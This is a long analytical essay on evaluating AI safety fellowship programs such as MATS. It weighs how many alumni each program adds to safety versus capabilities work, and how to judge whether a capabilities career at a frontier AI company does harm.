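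All the respondents had just been accepted to a program that took 15% of applicants, so they probably had better alternatives than the average applicant. They also knew that the organizers would read their answers. The main weakness is that the question covered only one winter. A student who would have spent that winter in class might have joined a safety team two years later even without the program.

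That makes it risky to compare the 37% with the 78% of earlier alumni who were doing alignment work in 2024. Some of the 41-percentage-point gap would have appeared with time even without the program, and alumni who were still in the field may have been more willing to answer the later survey. I would be surprised if the program's effect were that large.

Of the alumni who answered in 2024, 30% said they would have attended without a stipend. This seems like weak evidence in either direction about whether they would have entered the field without the program. People that motivated may well have found their way in on their own. But they answered after the program, when they knew what it had done for them, and someone can want mentoring enough to work for free because they can't get it elsewhere.

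Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, surveyed a wider group in 2023. It asked 329 people what had shaped their careers, according to Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 essay by a member of the funder's grantmaking staff. The respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Each listed their four most important influences without prompting, and 60% named at least one program or organization that the funder's field-building team supported. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, which was then quite new.

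According to the essay, the funder found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organizations themselves, and respondents may have thought of the funder's grantees because the funder was asking. The answers also mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. An important influence isn't always decisive. A person who lists a university group among four influences might have reached the same job through the other three alone.

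A better response rate wouldn't fix this. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take a similar survey in 2020, offered each of them $200, and got replies from 217, or about 90%. But its advisers had chosen the invitees because their careers looked especially valuable, and some of the advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about. An alumnus who had left for a pretraining team would probably not have been on the list. Surveys like these can show that programs influence people who go on to do safety work, but not how many other people the same programs helped into capabilities work.

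The evidence suggests that MATS and similar programs add some safety careers, though fewer than their placement rates imply. We don't know whether they increase or decrease the number of people working on capabilities, because nobody has published a good estimate of how many alumni would have joined capabilities teams without a program.

Programs also change what their mentors do. In the survey of mentors by Rocket and colleagues, 74% said mentoring took time from projects they pursued outside MATS. Many mentors are experienced safety researchers, so the evaluator should subtract this lost research from the program's contribution to safety. The median mentor reported getting 10% more done thanks to MATS's research managers, which offsets some of the loss.

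### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

The obvious way to improve on these surveys is to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare them with participants. None of the 17 programs in the 2026 audit had published such a comparison, although nearly all of them have lists of rejected applicants.

Research on public service fellowships offers a model for estimating what a program changed. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, by The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US programs. It compares how employment changed over time for fellows and for finalists who didn't take part, using professional profiles instead of surveys. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then shrank, but was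 still there eight years after the fellowship began.

The People Lab also looked at where the finalists went and found more of them in universities, consulting, law, software and banking. An AI safety version of this analysis could use a single search of public profiles to estimate the "without" totals for both safety and capabilities.

MATS has enough applicants to compare its fellows with people on its waitlist. The unsigned website *MATS fellow selection* puts the summer 2026 program at about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers and 63 people waitlisted. Selection looks noisy, because in three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. Those figures cover only people who got in, so they don't prove that waitlisted applicants were just as good, but the two groups are probably close enough for a useful comparison.

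One cohort would be too small to settle whether the program changes how many people go into capabilities work. If about 10% of both groups ended up in that work, the margin of error on the difference between 120 fellows and 63 waitlisted people would be about 9 percentage points. Pooling five cohorts of that size would cut it to about 4 points. But an effect on safety careers as large as the 30-point effect on government careers would show up in a single cohort.

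Near misses also give a better estimate of the program's effect on the last few fellows admitted than on the best ones. Some organizers think a few exceptional participants produce most of a program's value, and they may have turned down nobody comparable. But exceptional people are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. A funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places needs to know the effect on the last few fellows admitted.

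### Skills, credentials and contacts

A program can increase capabilities hiring without persuading anyone that capabilities work is a good idea. Some fellows arrive wanting to work at a frontier company in whatever role they can get, and the program makes them easier to hire.

In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni how it had helped them in hiring rounds. 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them something to show employers, and 8% said it had contributed nothing to their progress. *MATS fellow selection* describes the 2025 survey, which had 123 respondents, of whom 32 credited better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. The site's commentary ranks connections and credentials above skills, but skills come first in its table.

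All of this help is just as useful for a capabilities job. A fellow who learns to run large experiments for a safety project can run them for a pretraining team, and a reference from a respected researcher at Anthropic will impress hiring managers on its capabilities teams too. The two surveys don't separate help that led to safety jobs from help that led to capabilities jobs, so an evaluator can't tell how often the latter happened.

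MATS did ask alumni whether it had had a negative effect on any of the outcomes they reported, such as job offers. That question is about harm to the alumnus. Someone delighted with a new job in pretraining would truthfully answer no. More useful questions would be:

- What would you most likely be doing today if the program hadn't existed? Please give a percentage each for safety, capabilities and other work.
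- Had you applied to this employer, or planned to, before the program?
- Which skills from the program do you use in your current job?
- Did anyone you met through the program refer you, recommend you or tell you about the opening?
- Would you have passed the interviews a year earlier?

Asking the first question repeatedly matters more than its exact wording. If applicants give percentages before they know whether they got in, the evaluator can later check those forecasts against what rejected applicants did. It would also help if someone outside the program collected the answers in confidence, because alumni who work on capabilities may not want to tell the people who trained them.

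### Replacement in hiring

In the table so far, an alumnus who joins a pretraining team counts as one more person doing capabilities work. But if the alumnus had turned the job down, the company might have hired the next candidate. In that case, the added harm is the difference between the two candidates' work, plus the effect of whatever the next candidate does instead.

Suppose an average capabilities researcher produces 1 unit of progress, the alumnus would produce 1.2, and the next candidate for the job would produce 1. If the next candidate leaves AI, the program has added only 0.2. If they take another capabilities job that would have stayed empty, it has added the full 1.2. With a 30% chance of the second outcome, the expected addition is 0.2 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.5. The next candidate might also take a job from a third person, and then the evaluator has to consider what that person does.

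Following everyone down the chain is hopeless, but standard supply and demand gives a shortcut. When one more qualified person enters a labor market, the number of people employed in it rises by:

D / (D + S)

Here D is the percentage by which employers would expand hiring if pay fell by 1%, and S is the percentage by which the supply of qualified workers would grow if pay rose by 1%. If D is 1 and S is 2, one extra candidate adds a third of an employee. If companies would hire every strong researcher they could find at current pay, D is very large and nearly all of the candidate's career is additional work. If the computing budget fixes team size, D is close to zero and almost none of it is additional.

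If a program makes a fellow a better engineer, the company that hires them gains skill it wouldn't otherwise have had. But a fellow who gained only a prestigious credential may get the job over an equally good candidate, in which case the program has added very little capabilities work.

The same test applies to safety jobs, though a program's supporters have less reason to bring it up there. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It found that organizations lacked senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so they hired very selectively and turned away promising people, and that AI automation was raising the bar for newcomers. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projected that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs in 2026, even though many programs accepted fewer than 3% of applicants.

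With that many strong juniors competing for few places, an alumnus who gets an entry-level safety job has probably beaten someone nearly as good. The runner-up may then take a capabilities job, which makes the placement worth even less. An alumnus who learns to supervise others is much harder to replace and may let an organization hire people it would otherwise have turned away.

Direct evidence about frontier companies is harder to find. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, collected accounts of technology hiring in 2026. One engineer had heard from recruiters that every job drew over 1,000 applicants, 98% of whom they considered unqualified. If those figures are right, each opening has at least 20 qualified applicants, though many of them will have applied to dozens of other jobs. The account is also secondhand and covers technology jobs in general. A specialist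 who can train frontier models may be much harder to replace.

These guesses matter a lot. For example, MATS alumni hold 8 safety jobs for every capabilities job, and we can assume for simplicity that MATS caused all of these alumni to enter those job markets.

| Share of safety jobs others would have filled equally well | Share of capabilities jobs others would have filled equally well | Added safety careers per added capabilities career |
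|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 8 |
| 50% | 80% | 20 |
| 80% | 80% | 8 |
| 80% | 50% | 3.2 |

An evaluator who discounts only the capabilities jobs for replacement will make almost any program look good. In the current market, the last row seems at least as plausible as the second, because safety organizations are turning away good juniors while frontier companies have more money to expand. If the evaluator already adjusts for replacement when counting added careers, w should be the harm of one additional career, because discounting w as well would count replacement twice.

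A program could narrow the range of estimates by asking each alumnus's hiring manager whom they would have hired instead, how much worse that person would have been, and whether the post might have stayed empty. Frontier companies may refuse to answer, but safety organizations that depend on the same funders as the program have good reason to cooperate.

### When several programs helped the same person

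Many alumni pass through more than one program. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 fellows, 21.5% had done more than one fellowship. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, says in the Multiplier essay that by default he had expected to go into finance. He lists a summer program, a university group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships among the things that changed his mind. His move from "other work" to "safety" is worth 1 in the path table, and several organizations could each claim full credit for it.

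The notes to the 2018 review by 80,000 Hours give an example of double counting. Sally changes her career plan, which produces 50 units of good. Group A spent 49 hours helping her and Group B spent one. She wouldn't have changed her plan if either group hadn't helped, so each can correctly say that its help made a difference of 50 units. Adding their reports gives 100 units, twice the value of the change.

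The opposite problem arises when help from either group would have been enough. Removing just one group would have changed nothing, so each group's counterfactual impact is zero. The reports then add up to zero, even though Sally changed her plan.

80,000 Hours kept using counterfactual impact anyway, because every other method of sharing credit it had considered had major drawbacks. One well-known method is the Shapley value, which is the average of what a group adds across every possible order in which the groups could arrive. The shares always add up to the total impact, and each group gets 25 units in both of Sally's cases. But a group's share of the credit can differ from what would be lost without it. If Group B is about to close and Sally needs both groups, saving it is worth 50 units, even though its fair share of the credit is 25.

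The counterfactual figure can mislead a funder who pays for both groups. Suppose the money for each group could have produced 30 units of good elsewhere. If the funder evaluates each group on the assumption that the other will continue, each grant appears to produce 50 units, so the funder renews both. But the two grants together produce only 50 units, and the same money could have produced 60 elsewhere. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, 80,000 Hours and many university groups, so it should value them together as well as separately.

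A program should use the same rule to assign blame as it uses to assign credit. If it takes full credit for every safety researcher it helped, it can't share the blame for its pretraining engineers with everyone else who taught them. For example, suppose a university group and a fellowship were both necessary for someone to join a pretraining team, and that person would otherwise have worked outside AI. Each then has a counterfactual effect of −w, or −w/2 under the Shapley value.

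## Deciding whether a capabilities career is a harm

Scoring an alumnus on a pretraining team as −w counts the job as a loss only if w is positive, and people who have thought hard about AI risk disagree about whether w is positive. Some would urge the alumnus to quit, some would first ask about the team and the employer, and some would count the job among the program's successes.

A capabilities career can raise the risk in some ways and lower it in others. The sign of w depends on the total of these effects, so one good or bad effect doesn't determine it.

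| Channel | Does harm if | Does good if |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier powerful systems | Safety research and regulation needed the lost time | The benefits of having AI sooner outweigh the added risk |
| Racing | Rivals speed up or cut corners in response | Rivals lose talent and slow down |
| One company's position | The company is no more careful than the rivals it overtakes | It is more careful, and would use a lead to slow down |
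| Influence from inside | The alumnus makes the company look responsible but changes nothing | The alumnus changes an important decision |
| Skills | The alumnus never leaves capabilities work | The alumnus takes the skills into safety work |
| Warnings to the public | Money or loyalty keeps the alumnus quiet | The alumnus sees a danger that outsiders can't, and speaks up |
| Donations | Owning shares distorts the alumnus's judgment | Safety work gets money it would otherwise have lacked |

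### The case for staying away

Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of AI Safety Camp, argues that safety researchers have done great harm by working for AI companies. His main evidence is that people who worried about AI risk, including several future founders of Anthropic, led much of the work behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before 2021. They also published "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. They expected someone else to build such models soon anyway, and hoped to use their lead to make the models safe.

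Ellen answers that nobody else was preparing to train language models at that scale. Google's leaders made it a priority only after ChatGPT came out, and Chinese investors waited for the same proof that the technology could make money. He guesses that OpenAI caused a product like ChatGPT to arrive at least a few years earlier, and he knows of no safety research from the same people that could make up for it.

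This history is good evidence that a few people can start a race. But they were research leaders at a time when most competitors doubted that large language models were worth the cost, and Ellen says that people who joined Anthropic later are probably not his target. An engineer who joins a pretraining team in late 2026 won't convince rivals that large models are worth the cost, but might still help the company release a model slightly sooner, which rivals then hurry to match. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) mentions in a note that there is also an opposing effect, because companies compete for the same chips, investors and staff, so helping one company can hurt another.

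Ellen also thinks some safety jobs at these companies are close to ceremonial, and that companies use them to look responsible, avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. Someone replied that even a powerless safety researcher can talk to capabilities colleagues over lunch, keep a record of what goes on and blow the whistle on reckless behavior. Ellen called whistleblowing the crux, and said that if some employees had the courage to do it, he would have some hope that their presence was good overall.

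Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a broader appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He doesn't condemn those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with preparing the next model for release. He rejects the argument that the United States must build advanced AI before China, and the belief at each company that only it would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely.

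Bengio offers an alternative employer, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. So he has an interest in recruiting people, but the offer also means he isn't asking them to give up technical work.

The argument that careless people will replace careful ones who leave is weaker for capabilities jobs than for safety jobs. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel caught between stopping, which lets less conscientious people take over, and continuing, which risks taking part in enormous harm. In capabilities jobs, a worried pretraining engineer and an unworried one will do much the same work on most days, so replacing one with the other matters only if the worried engineer would have objected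 to something and the objection would have worked.

### Whether faster AI is bad

The founders of Mechanize dispute that speeding up AI is a harm. They want AI to take over all human labor, expect enormous benefits from that, and don't share the usual worry about misaligned AI. On their view, work that speeds up AI does good, so w is negative.

This view depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, compared with how many people would die because of it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, so a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it loses in expectation if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths,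 the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent lowers it much further. A career that moves the date by only a few minutes has a far lower threshold because far fewer lives are at stake, but the conclusion is the same if its effect on the risk is proportionally smaller.

Benton reports that Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If the chance is 10%, a year's delay passes the stricter test if it removes at least about a thirteenth of the risk. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% would reject the delay even if it removed the risk entirely. So Mechanize's founders and Hubinger can disagree about the sign of w without either side making a reasoning mistake.

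A defender of Mechanize argued in an online discussion that most businesses do good, since buyers and sellers both gain from trade. That is a sensible default when a company's customers bear the risks of its products, but it is less useful here because an AI catastrophe would also kill people who never bought anything.

Another argument for speed is that slowing down now could make later progress more sudden. If research slows while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, a later breakthrough can use far more computing power at once, and society has less time to adapt. 80,000 Hours takes this "hardware overhang" argument seriously, but notes that OpenAI weakened its own version when its CEO, Sam Altman, pursued large chip ventures. The argument was stronger when models were weak, because it is a reason to build moderately capable systems early so that people can study them. Companies have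 already built systems well beyond that level.

One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gave an example of how lost time could be fatal. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an advanced AI to study and 10 years with one, and disaster comes 5 years after that AI is invented. Researchers then have to start well before the invention, and anyone who brings it forward takes away time they need. The example assumes that advanced AI only doubles the speed of research, which now looks low. But *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that researchers hadn't found technical ways to control the most advanced models. So far, safety research doesn't seem to be benefiting enough from the speed-up to keep pace.

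That makes acceleration look worse in late 2026 than it did when the experts wrote, before mid-2023. Some of the people closest to the work agree. Benton thinks just holding progress at today's pace could be a win, and Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has written that development is quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

### Helping the more careful company

Someone can think that faster AI is dangerous and still want a particular company to lead. According to 80,000 Hours, a responsible leading company could reduce the risk by setting safety standards that others copy, studying dangerous systems before anyone else has them, warning governments about what it finds and lobbying for good rules. A company can do all of this better when it leads, so an engineer who helps it stay ahead could be doing good without working on a safety project.

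There is some evidence that safety standards spread between AI companies. In 2023, Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which set out the safety measures it would take as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced similar policies over the following year, apparently influenced by Anthropic's.

The weakness of the plan is that a lead lowers the risk only if the leader will give up some of it to be cautious. Anthropic now seems less willing to do that alone. It has since dropped a pledge to halt development if it can't control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). When the company filed to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also read the filing as making self-improving AI the core of the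 business plan.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge was that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the center's newsletter, but the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI, so the count is weak evidence of what safety experts think. The charge also doesn't rebut the argument for helping the more careful company, because that argument depends only on Anthropic being safer than its rivals.

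*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay for people considering these jobs, applies a stricter test. A company passes if it can notice that its safety efforts are failing and will then stop scaling until it understands more. According to the essay, no major company passes. An engineer who agrees may still find one company better than another, but has much less reason to help any of them.

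Differences between companies matter even for alumni whom the program didn't push into capabilities work. One commenter in an online discussion scored an average frontier company at −100 per dollar spent and Anthropic at −75. By those scores, a program that moves an engineer from the average company to Anthropic does some good, although both jobs are harmful. The commenter also gave a substantial chance, below 50%, that Anthropic is the worst of the companies, because its reputation for safety could prevent good regulation. If so, the move does harm. An evaluator who treats all capabilities careers alike would record no effect in either case.

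### Advice that depends on the job

80,000 Hours' usual advice about working at frontier companies is "it's complicated". It recommends many jobs in safety research, security and policy, and thinks some of them are among the most valuable anywhere. It says most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and operations, mainly speed up AI, and tells readers to avoid them unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. It thinks a rule against any work that mainly accelerates AI is reasonable, but not decisive in every case.

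When 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) announced a major update to the review, they wrote that events of the previous year had made them more concerned about jobs at AI companies. Some critics think that some of the listings on the organization's job board are safety jobs in name only. 80,000 Hours has responded that the board doesn't knowingly list capabilities roles at frontier companies.

The review hasn't had a major update since August 2024, and one part is out of date. It says that work done after pretraining seems less likely to speed up the development of the most powerful systems. But reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards, usually happens after pretraining, and Mills names it as one of the techniques now driving rapid progress. An evaluator who relied on the old advice would be too lenient with alumni who build environments for this training.

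For its earlier *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone worried about AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. The eleven who answered split roughly three ways. Four advised against it by default, three thought worried people can often do good in such roles, and four said it depends on the work. The group was small and hand-picked, but its disagreement shows that an evaluator can't rely on expert consensus to decide whether a capabilities career is harmful.

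The experts are more useful on what the answer depends on:

- **The kind of work.** One expert would avoid work on the main obstacles to more general AI, such as making the training of large models more efficient, unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards. The same expert told students not to worry, because most student projects don't end up mattering much.
- **Publication.** Two experts particularly objected to publishing capabilities advances, since every other company can then use them. Someone who makes the same discovery and keeps it private does less harm.
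- **Seniority.** One expert supported junior roles for building skills, with precautions against a change of values, but thought that lobbying for safety from inside justifies only a very senior role. An alumnus in the middle of the hierarchy may have stopped learning much and still have little say.
- **Relations between companies.** One expert thought that capabilities work at a large company is good if the employee helps rival companies trust each other. Lowering one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it by 1%, without deception, would be enough. A 0.1% change might not be.

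That last condition would be very hard to check. The expert advised people who can't judge whether they are making such a difference to stay out of capabilities research altogether. That group probably includes most junior engineers.

Some people would also refuse harmful work even if someone else were certain to do it in their place. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a strong common-sense moral case for refusing. That could be a good reason for an alumnus to turn down a job, but it shouldn't affect w, which measures what changes in the world.

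### Whether insiders change what companies do

OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power employees can have. The nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as CEO, accusing him of dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. His return was the staff's biggest victory. The following spring, several senior people resigned from the team studying how to control superhuman AI, complaining of a lack of support. OpenAI had reportedly not given the team computing power it had publicly promised. The resignations didn't save the team, which OpenAI then dissolved.

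Employees have little formal power on their own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, meant to keep the company to its public mission, can elect and remove most of the board. Other employees receive shares that can vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. In a dispute over safety, employees could therefore use their votes to help the founders overrule the trust as easily as to support its check on them.

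Insiders mostly have to influence their companies through argument, and in 2026 they have been arguing a great deal. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release the strongest internal models, and people inside both companies are debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

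Those are real changes, and employees may have helped bring them about. But neither company said so, and public criticism, security failures or the threat of regulation could also explain them. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. These employees probably didn't have much influence over the biggest decisions.

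Employees can also lose their jobs for disagreeing, or appear to. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, according to the Associated Press. The company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings weren't about speaking out. The three disputed its account and feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings give employees another reason to hesitate before objecting to a launch.

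Public warnings are easier to observe. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of rushing to build self-improving systems that could threaten human survival. Others had left with similar warnings, but this time important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. That week, Coxon's resignation prompted Benton to publish his own reasons for leaving, and Bengio quoted Coxon in his appeal a month later. This partly meets Ellen's condition that insiders speak out.

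A program shouldn't credit its pretraining alumni with these warnings unless they gave them. Benton and Hubinger are safety researchers, so their statements are better evidence for the value of safety jobs at frontier companies than for the value of capabilities jobs. Capabilities staff see some things first, such as how quickly a training run is improving, and Benton worries that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. But someone who plans to warn the public needs to be willing to leave, and they can do that as well after two years as after twenty, so the plan doesn't require a long capabilities career.

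Insiders clearly influence the public debate and may have caused some delays, but nobody has shown that worried employees in ordinary capabilities roles have stopped or changed a major release. An evaluator should give such employees' influence a small positive value by default, and a larger one for an alumnus who can point to a particular decision they influenced.

### Pay, colleagues and changes of direction

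People who take a job at a company to change it may find their own views changing instead. Bengio writes that he dismissed his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours had noticed that people at AI companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and put much of this down to motivated reasoning and pressure to conform. Another could imagine someone joining to learn, making friends with AI researchers, and coming to think AI risk is overblown without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them when they joined.

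This evidence is anecdotal, and people who already think alignment is easy are more likely to join in the first place. A program could separate this selection effect from any effect of the job itself by asking alumni the same questions about risk every year, starting before they take the job.

Benton says many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the systems they are building. But their view of what they can do about the danger may change. Coxon described an atmosphere close to resignation, in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. An alumnus could keep believing everything the program taught them about AI risk and still spend ten years on work they think might end in disaster.

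High pay makes leaving harder, and companies often give employees more shares the longer they stay. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 may soon show how much this matters. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, many will be rich enough to work wherever they like. If capabilities staff then leave for safety jobs in large numbers, money was probably holding them back.

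The skills argument also depends on people leaving capabilities work. Suppose someone can either do safety work for 12 years, or spend two years learning on a capabilities team and then do 10 years of safety work at 1.3 times the usual output. If they are certain to return, the second path produces the equivalent of 13 years of safety work, one more than the first. If the chance of returning is 60%, the expected total is 7.8 years, which is a large loss even if the capabilities work does no harm. The second path produces more safety work only if the chance of returning is above 92%. For someone who can't get a safety job without the experience, the alternative is no safety work, so 7.8 expected years is much better.

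The MATS alumnus who moved from a capabilities team to safety projects shows that some people return, but we can't estimate a rate from one case. People who make the opposite move also have less reason to advertise it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try for other roles instead, which would push people towards capabilities before they start.

Nobody seems to have published how often alumni move between safety and capabilities. An evaluator who collects the data should report the number of people who move in each direction as well as the rates. Suppose a program has 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities, and each year 2% of the safety group moves to capabilities and 10% of the capabilities group moves to safety. In the first year, an average of 1.6 people would leave safety and 1 would join it, even though a capabilities worker is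 five times as likely to switch. If those rates persisted and nobody left either field, the ratio of safety to capabilities alumni would fall from 8 to 1 toward 5 to 1.

### Donations from salaries and shares

Donations of Anthropic equity could be very large. About half of the company's staff take part in its equity donation program (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Under plan documents filed with its registration statement, the company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would attract about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the offering price, but the filing calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

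None of these figures is broken down by cause, so an evaluator can't tell from them how much Anthropic staff have given or pledged to AI safety. If 1% of the employees' pledges and matching shares goes to safety, that is about $760 million, and if 10% does, it is $7.6 billion. Pollard found that global health and animal welfare charities were also hoping for a share, and wrote that the donors' priorities were uncertain. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that was a company decision, so it doesn't show how an individual engineer will give.

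For a single alumnus, the evaluator can start from the pledge. Suppose a newer employee pledges $2 million in shares, the company matches it, and a quarter of the $4 million total goes to safety. If supporting a researcher costs about $80,000 a year, the figure used in the AI Safety Camp assessment, that $1 million would pay for 12.5 years of safety research. This could outweigh a fair amount of harm from the alumnus's own work.

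The evaluator should discount the estimate for several reasons before including it in the valuation. If the company had hired someone else, that person might have received similar shares and given some of them away. Safety organizations that are short of experienced supervisors can't turn all the extra money into good research. The stock may fall, and money can sit for years in a donor-advised fund, a charitable giving account with no annual payout requirement, before a charity receives it. The evaluator should also subtract what the alumnus would have given on another salary.

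Donations also create a conflict of interest for the people doing the valuation, because a program that hopes for money from Anthropic's employees has a reason not to call their jobs harmful. Close ties already exist. For example, 80,000 Hours discloses that a cofounder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president. This doesn't make its advice wrong, but a funder should ask at least one person with no financial tie to an AI company to judge independently whether the jobs do more harm than good.

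### Recording the judgment

The evaluator can estimate the probabilities that each kind of capabilities career is harmful, neutral or beneficial overall, since a single verdict on all of them would hide most of these differences. The evaluator also needs to define "neutral", for example as an effect smaller than 1% of a safety career's in either direction. The table gives one plausible set of estimates for late 2026, for careers that the program added.

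| Role and employer | Harmful | Neutral | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at a frontier company no more careful than its rivals | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Pretraining, at a frontier company more careful than its rivals | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Senior capabilities manager with a say over releases, at the more careful company | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Junior engineer who plans to move to safety, at the more careful company | 45% | 25% | 30% |
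| Sales or fundraising, at any frontier company | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Medical AI, at a company that doesn't train frontier models | 10% | 60% | 30% |

To make the numbers easier to challenge, the evaluator should separate the general question about faster AI from the details of the job. The 60% in the second row comes from a 75% chance that faster AI is harmful. If it is, there is a 75% chance that this career does harm overall, after allowing for influence, skills and donations. If it isn't, the chance is 15%, because the career could still do harm in other ways, such as by helping the company resist good regulation:

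0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.60

A reader closer to Mechanize's founders might put the chance that faster AI is harmful at 10%. If the other two numbers stay the same, the result is 21%. Someone who agrees with Bengio might use 95% and get 72%. Readers can then see how much of their disagreement is about AI in general and how much is about the job.

These probabilities give the likely sign of w, but its average value also depends on the size of the harm or benefit. A career with a 60% chance of doing slight harm and a 25% chance of doing great good can be worth adding.

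Most of the uncertainty in these probabilities is about things the alumni in a row have in common, such as whether faster AI is dangerous and whether their employer is more careful. The second row therefore doesn't mean that, of ten alumni, six do harm and two or three do good. If the evaluator is wrong about something they share, the error applies to nearly all ten, and a larger program won't average it out. So the valuation should show the program's result separately for a positive, zero and negative w, with the probability of each.

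## Setting the size of the capabilities weight

An evaluator who decides that an added capabilities career does harm still needs to estimate how much. The published guesses for w, the capabilities weight, range from 0.01 to 0.2. An evaluator can check them by comparing the sizes of the safety and capabilities fields, or by estimating how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive if one more person worked on capabilities.

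### Published guesses

In 2023 MATS estimated that one more median scholar focused on AI safety would offset 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, which puts w between 0.1 and 0.2. Kidd argued that most capabilities researchers do "pointless" work such as image generation, and that safety research had more easy problems left to solve. He thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers, and at a w of 0.2, five would cancel out one safety scholar.

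The commenter who gave the 8 to 1 ratio for MATS alumni in 2026 thought the net-neutral ratio for median researchers was probably closer to 100 capabilities careers per safety career, though 10 wasn't "crazy". That makes w about 0.01, or 0.1 at the cautious end. They wrote that they "now" thought this, so they had presumably changed their mind, but they didn't explain why.

A commenter in another discussion suggested that, as a first guess, a program shouldn't worsen the existing ratio between the two kinds of researcher. They put the ratio at around 20 to 1, apparently meaning 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, which would make w equal to 0.05.

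At any of these weights, capabilities alumni barely reduce the value of a program like MATS. If MATS had caused every job in the 8 to 1 ratio, the capabilities jobs would offset 2.5% of its safety benefit at a w of 0.2 and about 0.1% at a w of 0.01.

But these estimates are judgments that nobody derived from data on what researchers produce. Kidd and the 2026 commenter, who apparently works at MATS, also both have reasons to hope that the number is small. And the estimates compare median researchers, while an alumnus on a frontier pretraining team isn't a median capabilities researcher in Kidd's sense.

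### What the sizes of the two fields imply

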